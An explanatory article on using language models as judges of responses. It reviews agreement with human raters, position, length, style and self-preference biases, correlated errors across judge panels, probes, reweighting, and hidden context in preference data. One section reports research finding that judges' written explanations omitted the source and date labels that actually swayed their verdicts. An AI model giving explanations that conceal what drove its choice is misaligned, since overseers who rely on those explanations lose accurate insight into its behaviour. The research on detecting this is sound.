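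In the study, Claude was the best individual judge and matched the clinicians on four of the eleven criteria. A judge matched on a criterion if the researchers were at least 95% confident that its average score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. The best weighted combination of judges matched the clinicians on five.

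No judge or combination of judges matched the clinicians on demographic bias. Nearly all the judges gave the answers perfect scores on this criterion, but the clinicians did not. Williams and colleagues think the overall gap between judges and clinicians comes mainly from clinical knowledge that the rubric doesn't contain. That would make it a case of hidden context, though a fairly mild one, because much of this knowledge could be written down. The researchers think adding Rwandan guidelines and information about local diseases to the prompt might narrow the gap.

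Judges may also agree with people more often when the questions are more specific. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, where clinicians wrote criteria for each case and the judge only decided whether an answer met them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 did as well as human judges on all 34 types of criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted chatbot answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time. The kappa was 0.852, which implies that they would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. A judge can evidently do very well when the categories are clear, but a question like "which answer do you prefer?" has no such categories.

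### Choosing between two acceptable texts

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate questions of taste. They built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, all written by language models, in genres from poetry to advertising copy. They first removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

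With two options, the chance level is 50%. The results, averaged over both languages except where noted, were:

| Type of judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 14 prompted language models, average | 53.9% |
| 7 reward models, average | 58.2% |
| Best prompted model (Doubao 1.5 Pro), English | 68.7% |
| Best reward model (RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B), English | 81.8% |

The prompted judges averaged only 53.9%, but some were clearly doing more than guessing. A judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%. Doubao scored 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too low to be explained by chance. It probably tended to choose the texts that the annotators had scored lower.

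The best reward model belongs to the RM-R1 family, and Ying and colleagues conclude that written reasoning like RM-R1's may be necessary for judging taste. But in their results, the other two RM-R1 models scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and prompted models with explicit reasoning did no better than those without it. The best model's starting point or training must also have mattered.

The averages for reward models also need some caution, because the English results for two of the models are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by only one point in the eighth, which looks like a copying error. The researchers stress how much accuracy varied by genre, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on scripts. But the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of English poems and 23 pairs of scripts, so a few verdicts could change either figure substantially.

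There is no figure for how often two annotators agreed, but at least two out of three had to favour the winning text, so annotators matched the final label at least 67% of the time on average. The true figure could be much higher. Doubao's 68.7% would be comparable with a human annotator's rate if that rate were 67%, but far below it if it were 90%. The annotators also applied a rubric for creative quality, which gave the top score to texts "suitable for publication". Because someone can recognise a poem as original without enjoying it, the labels may not show which text the annotators enjoyed more.

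In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. For each of 258 conversations, they placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it. In half the comparisons, a label marked the advertisement as sponsored. University students and researchers then compared two versions at a time on six criteria, including how naturally the text read, how noticeable the advertisement was and overall preference. They could choose either version or a tie, so random guessing would match their choice 33% of the time.

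Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same comparisons without special training. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on about 80% of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

| Judge | Marked as sponsored | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single untrained judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight untrained judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
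| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The majority vote was at most slightly better than the best single judge. Voting cancels out mistakes that judges make independently, but it can't correct a preference that most of them share. The small trained model beat the vote in both conditions, by 2.7 and 5.3 points.

The untrained judges' 50% accuracy is hard to interpret because the dataset has only one human label per question, so we can't tell how often two people would agree. If two people would agree 55% of the time, the judges did almost as well as a second person would have, but if they would agree 80% of the time, the judges did much worse.

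### Why a judge can get the ranking right and the votes wrong

A developer who uses a judge to compare two models may only need it to rank the better model higher overall. Agreement with people on single items is a poor guide to whether it will, because the ranking depends on whether the judge's errors cancel out.

Suppose one person votes on each of 100 prompts, and Model X beats Model Y by 52 votes to 48. Two judges then compare the same answers:

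| | X wins that the judge gives to Y | Y wins that the judge gives to X | Agreement | Kappa | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 20 | 20 | 60% | 0.20 | X wins 52–48 |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0.80 | Y wins 58–42 |

Judge 1 disagrees with people four times as often as Judge 2, but its errors cancel out, so it reproduces the human result exactly. Judge 2's few errors all favour Y and reverse the ranking.

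More generally, suppose that people prefer X on a share p of prompts, and a judge reverses each human choice with the same probability e. Then, on average:

X's win rate with the judge = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If e is 0.3, a human win rate of 70% becomes 58% and one of 60% becomes 54%. The models stay in the right order as long as e is below 0.5, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to four. The evaluator needs about six times as many prompts to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. Judge calls are cheap, so this may be worthwhile. However, more prompts don't help if the judge favours one model, because the same error appears in the larger sample.

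In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that models' average win rates with LLM judges closely followed their win rates with people, on both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. This was partly because the models were far apart, so moderate errors would seldom change their order. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did. A bias of that size makes little difference to the ranking of a model that is already well ahead, but it could easily reorder two that are nearly level.

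The two measures gave different results in the advertising study. Ai and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model, extended to allow ties, to turn the comparisons into a preference score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so each position would get 0.25 if nobody cared where the advertisement went. These human averages were very stable. When the researchers repeatedly split the conversations in half and estimated the scores for each half, the estimated reliability was about 0.97 for overall preference.

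People liked marked advertisements best at the end of the answer, which scored 0.364. They liked unmarked ones best late in the answer, which scored 0.352, compared with 0.281 for the end. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the end first in both conditions, so it identified people's favourite position only for marked advertisements. Yet its accuracy on individual questions about overall preference was similar in the two conditions, at 51.3% and 53.3%. Seven of the eight untrained judges wrongly ranked the end first for unmarked advertisements.

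Even when Claude had the same favourite as people, it greatly exaggerated the preference, giving the end position 0.846 where people gave it 0.364. A developer relying on Claude would have put a marked advertisement in the right place but badly misjudged how many readers would mind a different position.

A similar problem applies to the scores in the Rwandan study. A judge can match the clinicians' average on a criterion while misscoring many individual answers, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low. That would be acceptable for estimating a chatbot's overall performance, but not for identifying individual answers that could harm a patient.

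### What low agreement can't tell us

A weak LLM judge will disagree with people about matters of taste even when their reasons are visible in the text, so disagreement alone doesn't show that those reasons were hidden from the judge.

Giving a better judge the same input can show whether a judge's errors come from missing information or from failing to use the information it has. On WritingPreferenceBench, the best reward model saw the same two texts as the prompted judges and predicted 81.8% of the English labels. Most of those labels must therefore have been predictable from the texts, and the average prompted judge was failing to use that information. Qwen3-8B's 19-point gain from training on unmarked advertisements must also have come from better use of its input, because training gave it no access to what the annotators were thinking as they judged the new conversations.

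Training doesn't always help this much. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their larger J1 judge on artificial pairs, and it gained only 0.4 points on real human votes. Even where training helps more, the best model still missed 18% of English writing labels. Those mismatches could reflect hidden reasons, careless annotation or the model's shortcomings.

It is also unclear how much of a gain from training comes from learning people's taste. In the advertising study, much of it seems to have come from learning when people call a tie. On unmarked advertisements, the trained judge recognised 52.5% of the human ties, while GPT-5.4 recognised only 3.3%. Ties made up about 17% of the human labels, based on a calculation from the reported accuracies. When the annotator had picked a winner, GPT-5.4 agreed about 60% of the time and the trained judge about 56%. GPT-5.4 was also slightly ahead on marked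 advertisements, by about 59% to 58%.

This comparison is a little unfair to the trained judge, because a judge that calls more ties will inevitably miss some winners. Predicting when people have no preference is also useful. Still, the trained judge's lead over GPT-5.4 doesn't show that it was better at predicting which version people would like.

Some of the gain could also come from the benchmark's design. It has only four advertisement positions, so a judge could learn a rule such as "people prefer late advertisements to early ones" and apply it without reading the conversation. The main comparison did not include such a rule, so it is hard to say how much more the trained judge had learned. On unmarked advertisements, the trained judge was most accurate (70.3%) at judging which advertisement was easier to notice, a question on which a position rule should work well. Its accuracy for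 overall preference was 59.1%.

A rule like that may reflect readers' real taste. For example, most readers may dislike an advertisement at the top of an answer. But the rule only describes what is typical of the group, so it won't help the judge predict the preference of a reader who would rather see the advertisement first.

The result on creative writing is better evidence of general knowledge, because RM-R1's developers trained it on other preference datasets, so it could not have learned these annotators' habits. However, although the researchers tried to exclude pairs with large differences in length, the lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation of 1,802, about three times the 593 for the rejected ones. If the very long texts usually won, a judge could have gained some of its accuracy by favouring length.

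Researchers could check for this by measuring how well length alone predicts the labels. They could test the advertising judge on labels from new annotators and on advertisements in positions it never saw in training. A judge that had only learned one panel's habit of calling ties would lose its advantage with the new annotators, and one that had only memorised the order of the four positions would perform poorly on a fifth.

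## Do judges misjudge responses, or weigh them differently from people?

When a judge picks the long necklace response and a shopper picks the short one, the judge may have made a mistake, such as favouring whichever response came first. Or it may have correctly identified the long response as fuller and the short one as quicker to read, as the shopper did, but given fullness more weight. Better engineering can reduce mistakes, but a difference in weights is harder to fix because there is no correct weighting until someone decides whose preferences the judge should follow.

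### Measuring position, length and self-preference bias

Researchers usually test for a bias by building pairs of responses that differ in only one respect. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with pairs on which an unbiased judge should call a tie, and scored each bias as:

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the target − share where it picks the other response

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge always picks the target. If a judge picks the longer response on 30 of 50 pairs and the shorter one on 8, and calls 12 ties, its length bias is (30 − 8) / 50 = 0.44.

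The position bias test uses two identical responses, and the target is the one shown first. The length bias test pairs responses averaging 64 words with padded versions that average 178 words but add no new facts. Soumik also measured style bias, using the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own model or model family. It is hard to measure because two models' responses may differ in quality as well as origin. Zheng and colleagues addressed this by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with people's, and found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers. Soumik instead asked pairs of models to answer the same questions at the same depth, and found that judges varied in which model family they preferred and didn't consistently favour their own.

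Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges. Most of the other scores were much larger, although GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length:

| Judge | Length bias | Style bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025, so the sizes may be different for newer models.

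The position result is only weak evidence against position bias, because a judge can detect that two identical texts match and call a tie. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 400 real comparisons from MT-Bench in both orders, counting contradictory verdicts as ties raised its number of ties from 12 to 54. Order therefore seems to have affected about one verdict in ten, even though the judge didn't favour the first position overall. Small models can have a severe position bias. In JudgeProfile, Cao and colleagues found that their two smallest judges picked the second response about 80% of the time when comparing individual qualities.

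Judges with a length bias can still recognise useful detail. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. Three of them also tended to pick the longer version when the extra words added little.

Style bias is harder to classify as a fault. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the Markdown and plain versions of 30 pairs. They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Four of the five judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. So people were divided, perhaps leaning slightly towards Markdown, while most of the judges strongly preferred it. The preference also varied by topic. Claude's style bias was 1.00 on maths questions and 0.00 on creative writing, which makes sense if headings and lists help with a calculation but not with a story.

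Position bias is a fault under almost any standard, because nobody wants a verdict to depend on which response came first. But if a judge prefers longer or more heavily formatted responses, that is a fault only to the extent that readers' preferences differ.

### What countermeasures achieve

Soumik compared several ways to improve a judge without retraining it. The most effective one on MT-Bench combined the order swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how this combination affected agreement with human labels (ties included) and length bias.

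| Judge | Agreement before | Agreement after | Length bias before | Length bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the method didn't make judges more neutral about length. Four of the five moved towards longer responses, including the three whose agreement with people rose most. Either the gains came from something else, or the MT-Bench raters also liked longer answers. Part of Flash's gain may come from calling more ties, which rose from 17 to 65 on a set where people called 97. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because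 its ties fell from 98 to 50.

Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before the judge sees the responses, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Removing the differences would prevent the bias, but it would also hide something that some readers care about.

A countermeasure can also make a judge worse. In the LLMBar benchmark, each comparison has one clearly better response and another that is superficially appealing. The order swap lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on it from 73.4% to 62.3% because it produces more ties, which are always wrong when one response is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the same benchmark from 74.0% to 87.0%.

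### Influences that the explanation leaves out

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, tested whether an evaluator can spot a judge's bias by reading its explanation. They added a sentence about where each response came from, such as that a human expert wrote it or that it dates from 1950, then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories.

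GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. It picked the same answer only 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts depended on the dates. Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, but 61% of the time when those labels were reversed. Some other shifts were only three or four points, which could easily be chance in a sample this small.

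None of the explanations mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

A date can be a sensible reason to distrust a factual answer, since knowledge from 1950 may be outdated, but it is a much weaker reason to prefer one story to another. In both cases, someone reading the judges' explanations would not have learned that the labels mattered. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so the judges probably wrote each explanation after the choice was fixed. A judge that reasons first might disclose more, although Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which step-by-step reasoning also omitted what had influenced a model's answer.

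### Why nine judges may count for two

Combining several judges should help if they make different mistakes. According to the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), a majority vote becomes steadily more accurate as the group grows if each voter is better than chance and votes independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent LLM judges are. Nine judges from seven model families each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled every pair, and their majority answer counted as correct. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics:

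effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if φ is 0, but only one if φ is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise the number of effective votes above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

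All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they could use the correct answers.

The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best, and a panel is still useful without them. Based on Kohli's error rates, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

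These tasks are closer to reading comprehension than to taste. Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, on pairwise comparisons of responses. In the advertising study by Ai and colleagues, a vote of eight judges was at best slightly better than the best single judge.

### Agreement between judges is not agreement with people

Judges might agree because they all recognise quality, or because they share a standard that people don't. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by comparing judges with judges, judges with people, and people with people. Five judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The figures below are average correlations between pairs of raters.

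| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% as much as people agreed with each other. That figure was 66% for hallucinations and 88% for task quality.

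The researchers also express these results as angles, which is where the "geometry" comes from. They treat each rater's scores as a vector. The angle between two vectors is 0° when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 90° when they are unrelated. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured the judges and a third person against the average of the same two people. On linguistic acceptability, the judges were at 75.4° and the third person at 64.4°. On task quality, the judges were at 60.7° and the third person at 56.4°.

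A larger panel wouldn't close a gap like this. As the number of equally correlated judges grows, the correlation between their average score and one person's scores approaches:

limit = (judge-person correlation) / √(judge-judge correlation)

For linguistic acceptability, the average of a very large group of judges would have a correlation of 0.207 / √0.356, or about 0.35, with one person. The average of a very large group of people would have a correlation of √0.357, or about 0.60, with one more person. Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but keeps the tendencies they share, which are only weakly related to those people share.

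Mukherjee and colleagues treat hallucinations as a subjective rubric, which is debatable because people can often check whether an answer has invented something. Low agreement there could mean that the judges missed invented facts, not that they had different values. The linguistic result is also ambiguous, because the judges may have applied a different standard of good Odia or Tamil, or they may know these languages less well than the raters. So a gap in agreement shows that judges share something people don't, but not whether it is a standard or a weakness.

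### Reading a judge's activations

A judge can give a wrong verdict even if it had the information for a right one. As a language model processes text, it produces internal numerical values called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from these activations without changing the judge.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on 50 judges whose activations are open to inspection. They compared each probe with the judge's own verdict, averaged over both response orders. These are the average accuracies on six of their eight benchmarks:

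| Benchmark | Verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (hard cases) | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| MT-Bench | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The 39-point gain on LLMBar may partly reflect response length, because the better response there is usually the shorter one. A rule that always picks the shorter response scores 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Some information about quality therefore seems to remain, though much less than the 39-point gain suggests.

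The probe's advantage over the verdict was largest on benchmarks where length strongly predicted the human label, and it nearly disappeared on Arena and JudgeBench. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the probe did worse than the verdict. Probes also had no advantage when judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. Reading activations thus helps most when a surface feature is misleading the judge, and much less with ordinary preferences, which are the harder problem.

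As Mukherjee and Sitaram point out, a successful probe shows that the judge's activations contain information that can predict a preference, not that the judge used it. The activations may record that one response is longer, clearer or more cautious, while the probe learns from human labels how much each difference matters. In that case, the probe would be correcting how the judge weighs these differences as much as it corrects the judge's mistakes.

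### Separating perception from prioritization

JudgeProfile tries to measure directly how much weight judges give to different qualities. Cao and colleagues split a verdict into perception (how the judge compares two responses on individual qualities) and prioritization (how much each quality matters to the overall choice). They asked 21 judges for overall verdicts on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Separately, they asked which response had more of each of 87 qualities, including clarity, humour, factual accuracy and hedging.

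The judge compared each quality in both response orders. If it named the same response both times, the researchers recorded +1 for A or −1 for B. Otherwise they recorded 0. They then looked for the weights that best predicted the judge's overall verdicts:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is a recorded comparison on one quality, each w is the weight of that quality, b is a constant, and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The weights summarise how the judge behaves, not how it computes a verdict internally.

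Two judges can agree on what two responses are like and still tend to prefer different ones. Suppose both judges find the long necklace response more detailed and the short one more concise. One judge weights detail at 0.8 and concision at 0.3, so with b at 0 it picks the long response with probability σ(0.8 − 0.3), or 62%. The other judge has those weights reversed, so it picks the long response with probability 38%.

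Cao and colleagues found many cases of this kind. They left out two small judges with severe position bias and compared the other 19 in pairs. Two judges agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities even when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. With all 21 judges included, the 85.9% figure fell to 83.6%.

In one example, 8 of 19 judges preferred one home-workout plan and 11 preferred the other. All 19 rated the second plan as more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer on insightfulness rated the first as more insightful.

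The fitted weights also seem to reflect real tendencies in each judge. When the researchers estimated the same judge's weights from separate halves of the data, the results were very similar, with reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

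### How much do judges agree on what they see?

The 85.9% figure covers only comparisons where each judge named the same response in both orders. When the two judges had chosen different winners, these made up 22% of the possible comparisons. Using just one order raised the share to 48% but lowered agreement to 69.5%. When "no clear difference" was counted as a third possible answer, Cohen's kappa was 0.425 for individual qualities and 0.491 for overall verdicts, so judges agreed less about the qualities than about the winner. They largely agree on which response has more of a quality when both see a clear difference, but they often disagree on whether there is one.

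Agreement was also below average on some qualities. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% and on whether the final answer was correct only 66.0%. One judge may simply be wrong about the last two, which were among the qualities with the largest weights.

A stricter test uses only cases where two judges both gave stable answers on at least 20 qualities and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 26% across the whole collection. Judges who agree on the qualities therefore disagree less often about the winner, though this may be partly because clear-cut pairs of responses produce agreement on everything. The researchers collected overall verdicts with the responses in only one order, so position effects probably account for some of the 14.5%.

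A small human study found a similar pattern. Seven people picked an overall winner in 23 pairs of responses and compared each pair on two or three qualities. On the 21 pairs where the LLM judges had disagreed, two people agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on the individual qualities 92.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen pairs and qualities that made the differences easy to inspect, which probably raised agreement on the qualities. Both percentages also measure agreement among people, so they don't show whether LLM judges see the same qualities that people do.

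### Refitting the weights

If a judge's weights are part of the problem, changing them should bring its verdicts closer to people's. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's comparisons of individual qualities but fitted new weights to the labels on 75% of the pairs in each dataset. On the remaining pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

Only nine of the 17 datasets use human labels. Two use preferences from AI models, and six use labels supplied by a benchmark. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks, has such obvious style differences that several reweighted judges scored almost perfectly. The average gain without RM-Bench was 3.99 points.

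The method needs few labels. With 256 per dataset, it beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four judges that the researchers tested both ways. Fine-tuning uses labels that give only the preferred response, A or B, and don't show whether the judge misread the responses or gave something the wrong weight. Refitting changes only the weights, so there is much less to learn from the labels.

The improvement is good evidence that weights matter, but the new weights aren't an exact measure of what people value. Suppose people care greatly about factual accuracy but the judge often gets it wrong. The weights that best predict people's choices would then give little importance to the judge's accuracy ratings, because those ratings are unreliable. Refitting can therefore compensate for the judge's mistakes while appearing to correct a difference in values.

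Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compare people and judges more directly in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, because they measured features of the text themselves instead of relying on a judge's readings. They analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions, and gave the same pairs to four LLM judges. For each feature, they estimated how much a typical difference (one standard deviation) changed a response's chance of winning, with other features held constant.

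| | More varied sources | More citations |
|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 points | −2.1 points |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 points | −12.8 points |

People liked variety but disliked a large number of citations. The effects were larger for the judges, but that may be only because human choices are noisier. Noise makes every effect look smaller, so the ratio of the two effects is more informative. For people, the number of citations mattered about twice as much as variety, and the same was true for Skywork, a model trained to compare responses. For Llama, a general chatbot, variety mattered more than three times as much as number. Llama therefore seems to weigh citations differently from people, while Skywork may weigh them in similar proportions but more consistently.

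Even here, some of the difference may come from missing information. The people could open the cited sources, while the judges were given only the citations. A researcher who opened a cited paper and found it irrelevant had information that Llama didn't have.

### Bridge: correcting the overall score

JudgeProfile needs 174 extra judge calls for every pair, one for each quality in each order. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a cheaper correction called Bridge. It starts with the judge's overall score and models how that score differs from people's:

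judge score = β × human score + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

The human score is an unobserved measure of how strongly people prefer one response over the other. Each x is a measurable difference between the responses, such as length or the use of Markdown, and γ is how much that difference shifts the judge relative to people. A β above 1 means the judge reacts more strongly than people to the same difference in quality.

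To fit the model, the researchers first obtain the probability of each verdict from the judge's token probabilities or from repeated runs. They convert those probabilities into a score and use human labels to estimate how that score and the chosen features together predict people's choices. Rearranging the equation then gives the corrected score:

human score = (judge score − γ₁x₁ − γ₂x₂ − …) / β

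Suppose a judge gives the long necklace response an 80% chance of being better. Its score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Suppose also that we estimate from human labels that β is 2 and that each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the judge's score. The long response has 303 more words, so length adds 0.91 to its score. The estimated human score is (1.39 − 0.91) / 2 = 0.24, or a 56% chance that a person would prefer the long response, if we ignore ties.

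Maia Polo and colleagues report that Bridge improved accuracy and predicted probabilities for six judges on two benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena. Rescaling the judge's score helped even without extra features.

The method also lets an evaluator test whether a feature such as length affects the judge's ratings and people's ratings differently, beyond what chance would explain. If people also prefer somewhat longer responses, removing the whole effect of length would make the judge less like them.

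Bridge doesn't show why a feature has an effect. A judge may favour long responses because it mistakes padding for substance or because it gives thoroughness more weight than people do, and Bridge would make the same correction in either case. Bridge also assumes a single human score for each pair, so it treats differences between people as random variation around a shared preference.

### What the remaining mismatches contain

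After Cao and colleagues refitted the weights, judges still disagreed with about 28% of the labels. Reasons the judges couldn't see may explain these disagreements, but several other explanations are at least as plausible.

Some labels are noisy. Mukherjee and Sitaram put human-human agreement on MT-Bench at 64.6%, and no set of weights can predict when a rater's attention lapses. The judges' disagreements about factual accuracy suggest that they also misread some responses.

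The formula also gives every quality one fixed weight per dataset, but people may want detail in an answer about tax and brevity in an answer about train times. They may combine qualities in ways that a sum can't represent, such as valuing detail only if the facts are right. Cao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their method also records only which response has more of a quality, so a slightly more detailed response counts the same as a far more detailed one.

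Fine-tuning provides some evidence that these limits matter. With all the training labels, it beat refitting the weights by 1.4 to 3.5 points on three of the four judges. The fine-tuned judges still saw only the text, so private reasons can't explain that part of the gap.

Isolating a hidden reason requires changing only the information given to the judge. For example, an evaluator could add the shopper's time limit to the necklace prompt and run the comparison again. If the judge then picked the short response, its original choice was probably due to missing information about the shopper. If it still picked the long one, the mismatch would more likely come from how it weighs brevity.

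## How well could any judge do if part of the reason for a choice is hidden?

Even a judge that never misread a response and weighed every quality as most people do would predict some votes wrongly, because people who read the same two responses can choose differently for reasons that aren't in the text. Simple arithmetic gives the highest score such a judge could reach. How much its errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know, since hidden reasons may leave a ranking of models unchanged or reverse it.

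### A model of hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the value of a response to a person as u(a, z). Here a is what the judge or reward model receives, and z is the hidden context. Each person picks the response with the higher value given their own z. The share of people who prefer A to B is then an average over everybody's hidden context:

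P(A preferred to B) = average over z of O(A, B, z)

O is 1 if u(A, z) is greater than u(B, z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if they are equal. In the necklace example, suppose 40 of 100 shoppers are in a hurry, and only those 40 choose the short response. The labels then split 60–40 in favour of the long response, but they don't show which shoppers were in a hurry.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe four sources of hidden context:

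- The person knows something that the model doesn't. For example, their preference may depend on the day of the week, which the data leave out.
- The dataset mixes objectives. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters picked the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful one in another.
- Different people want different things, and the developer combines their votes anonymously. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, give the example of a robot that hands people objects. The side that someone prefers may depend on which hand they use.
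- People make mistakes or choose inconsistently. The model treats this as random noise that shifts how a person values each response at that moment.

The last source makes hidden context much broader than private reasons. A lapse in a rater's attention, for example, is part of z but isn't a reason for the choice.

Even when a record leaves out context, a judge may be able to infer it from the text. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, the model could infer from the prompt whether the objective was helpfulness or harmlessness, because most of the requests for harmful content were in the harmlessness part of the data. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective.

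They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on the mixture. Hidden context can therefore do real damage, but only the part that the visible text doesn't reveal, and a shopper who types "quick question" reveals some of that context.

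### The highest agreement a judge can reach

Suppose a share p of people prefer A. A judge that knows nothing about the person has to give everyone the same verdict. If it picks A, it matches a random person with probability p, and if it picks B, with probability 1 − p. Choosing at random between A and B gives something in between. The best it can do is therefore:

ceiling = max(p, 1 − p)

Two random people agree if both pick A or both pick B:

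human-human agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Consider 100 pairs of responses. People split 90 to 10 on 60 of them and 55 to 45 on the other 40.

| Pairs | Split | Ceiling for a judge | Human-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90–10 | 90% | 82% |
| 40 | 55–45 | 55% | 50.5% |
| All 100 | | 76% | 69.4% |

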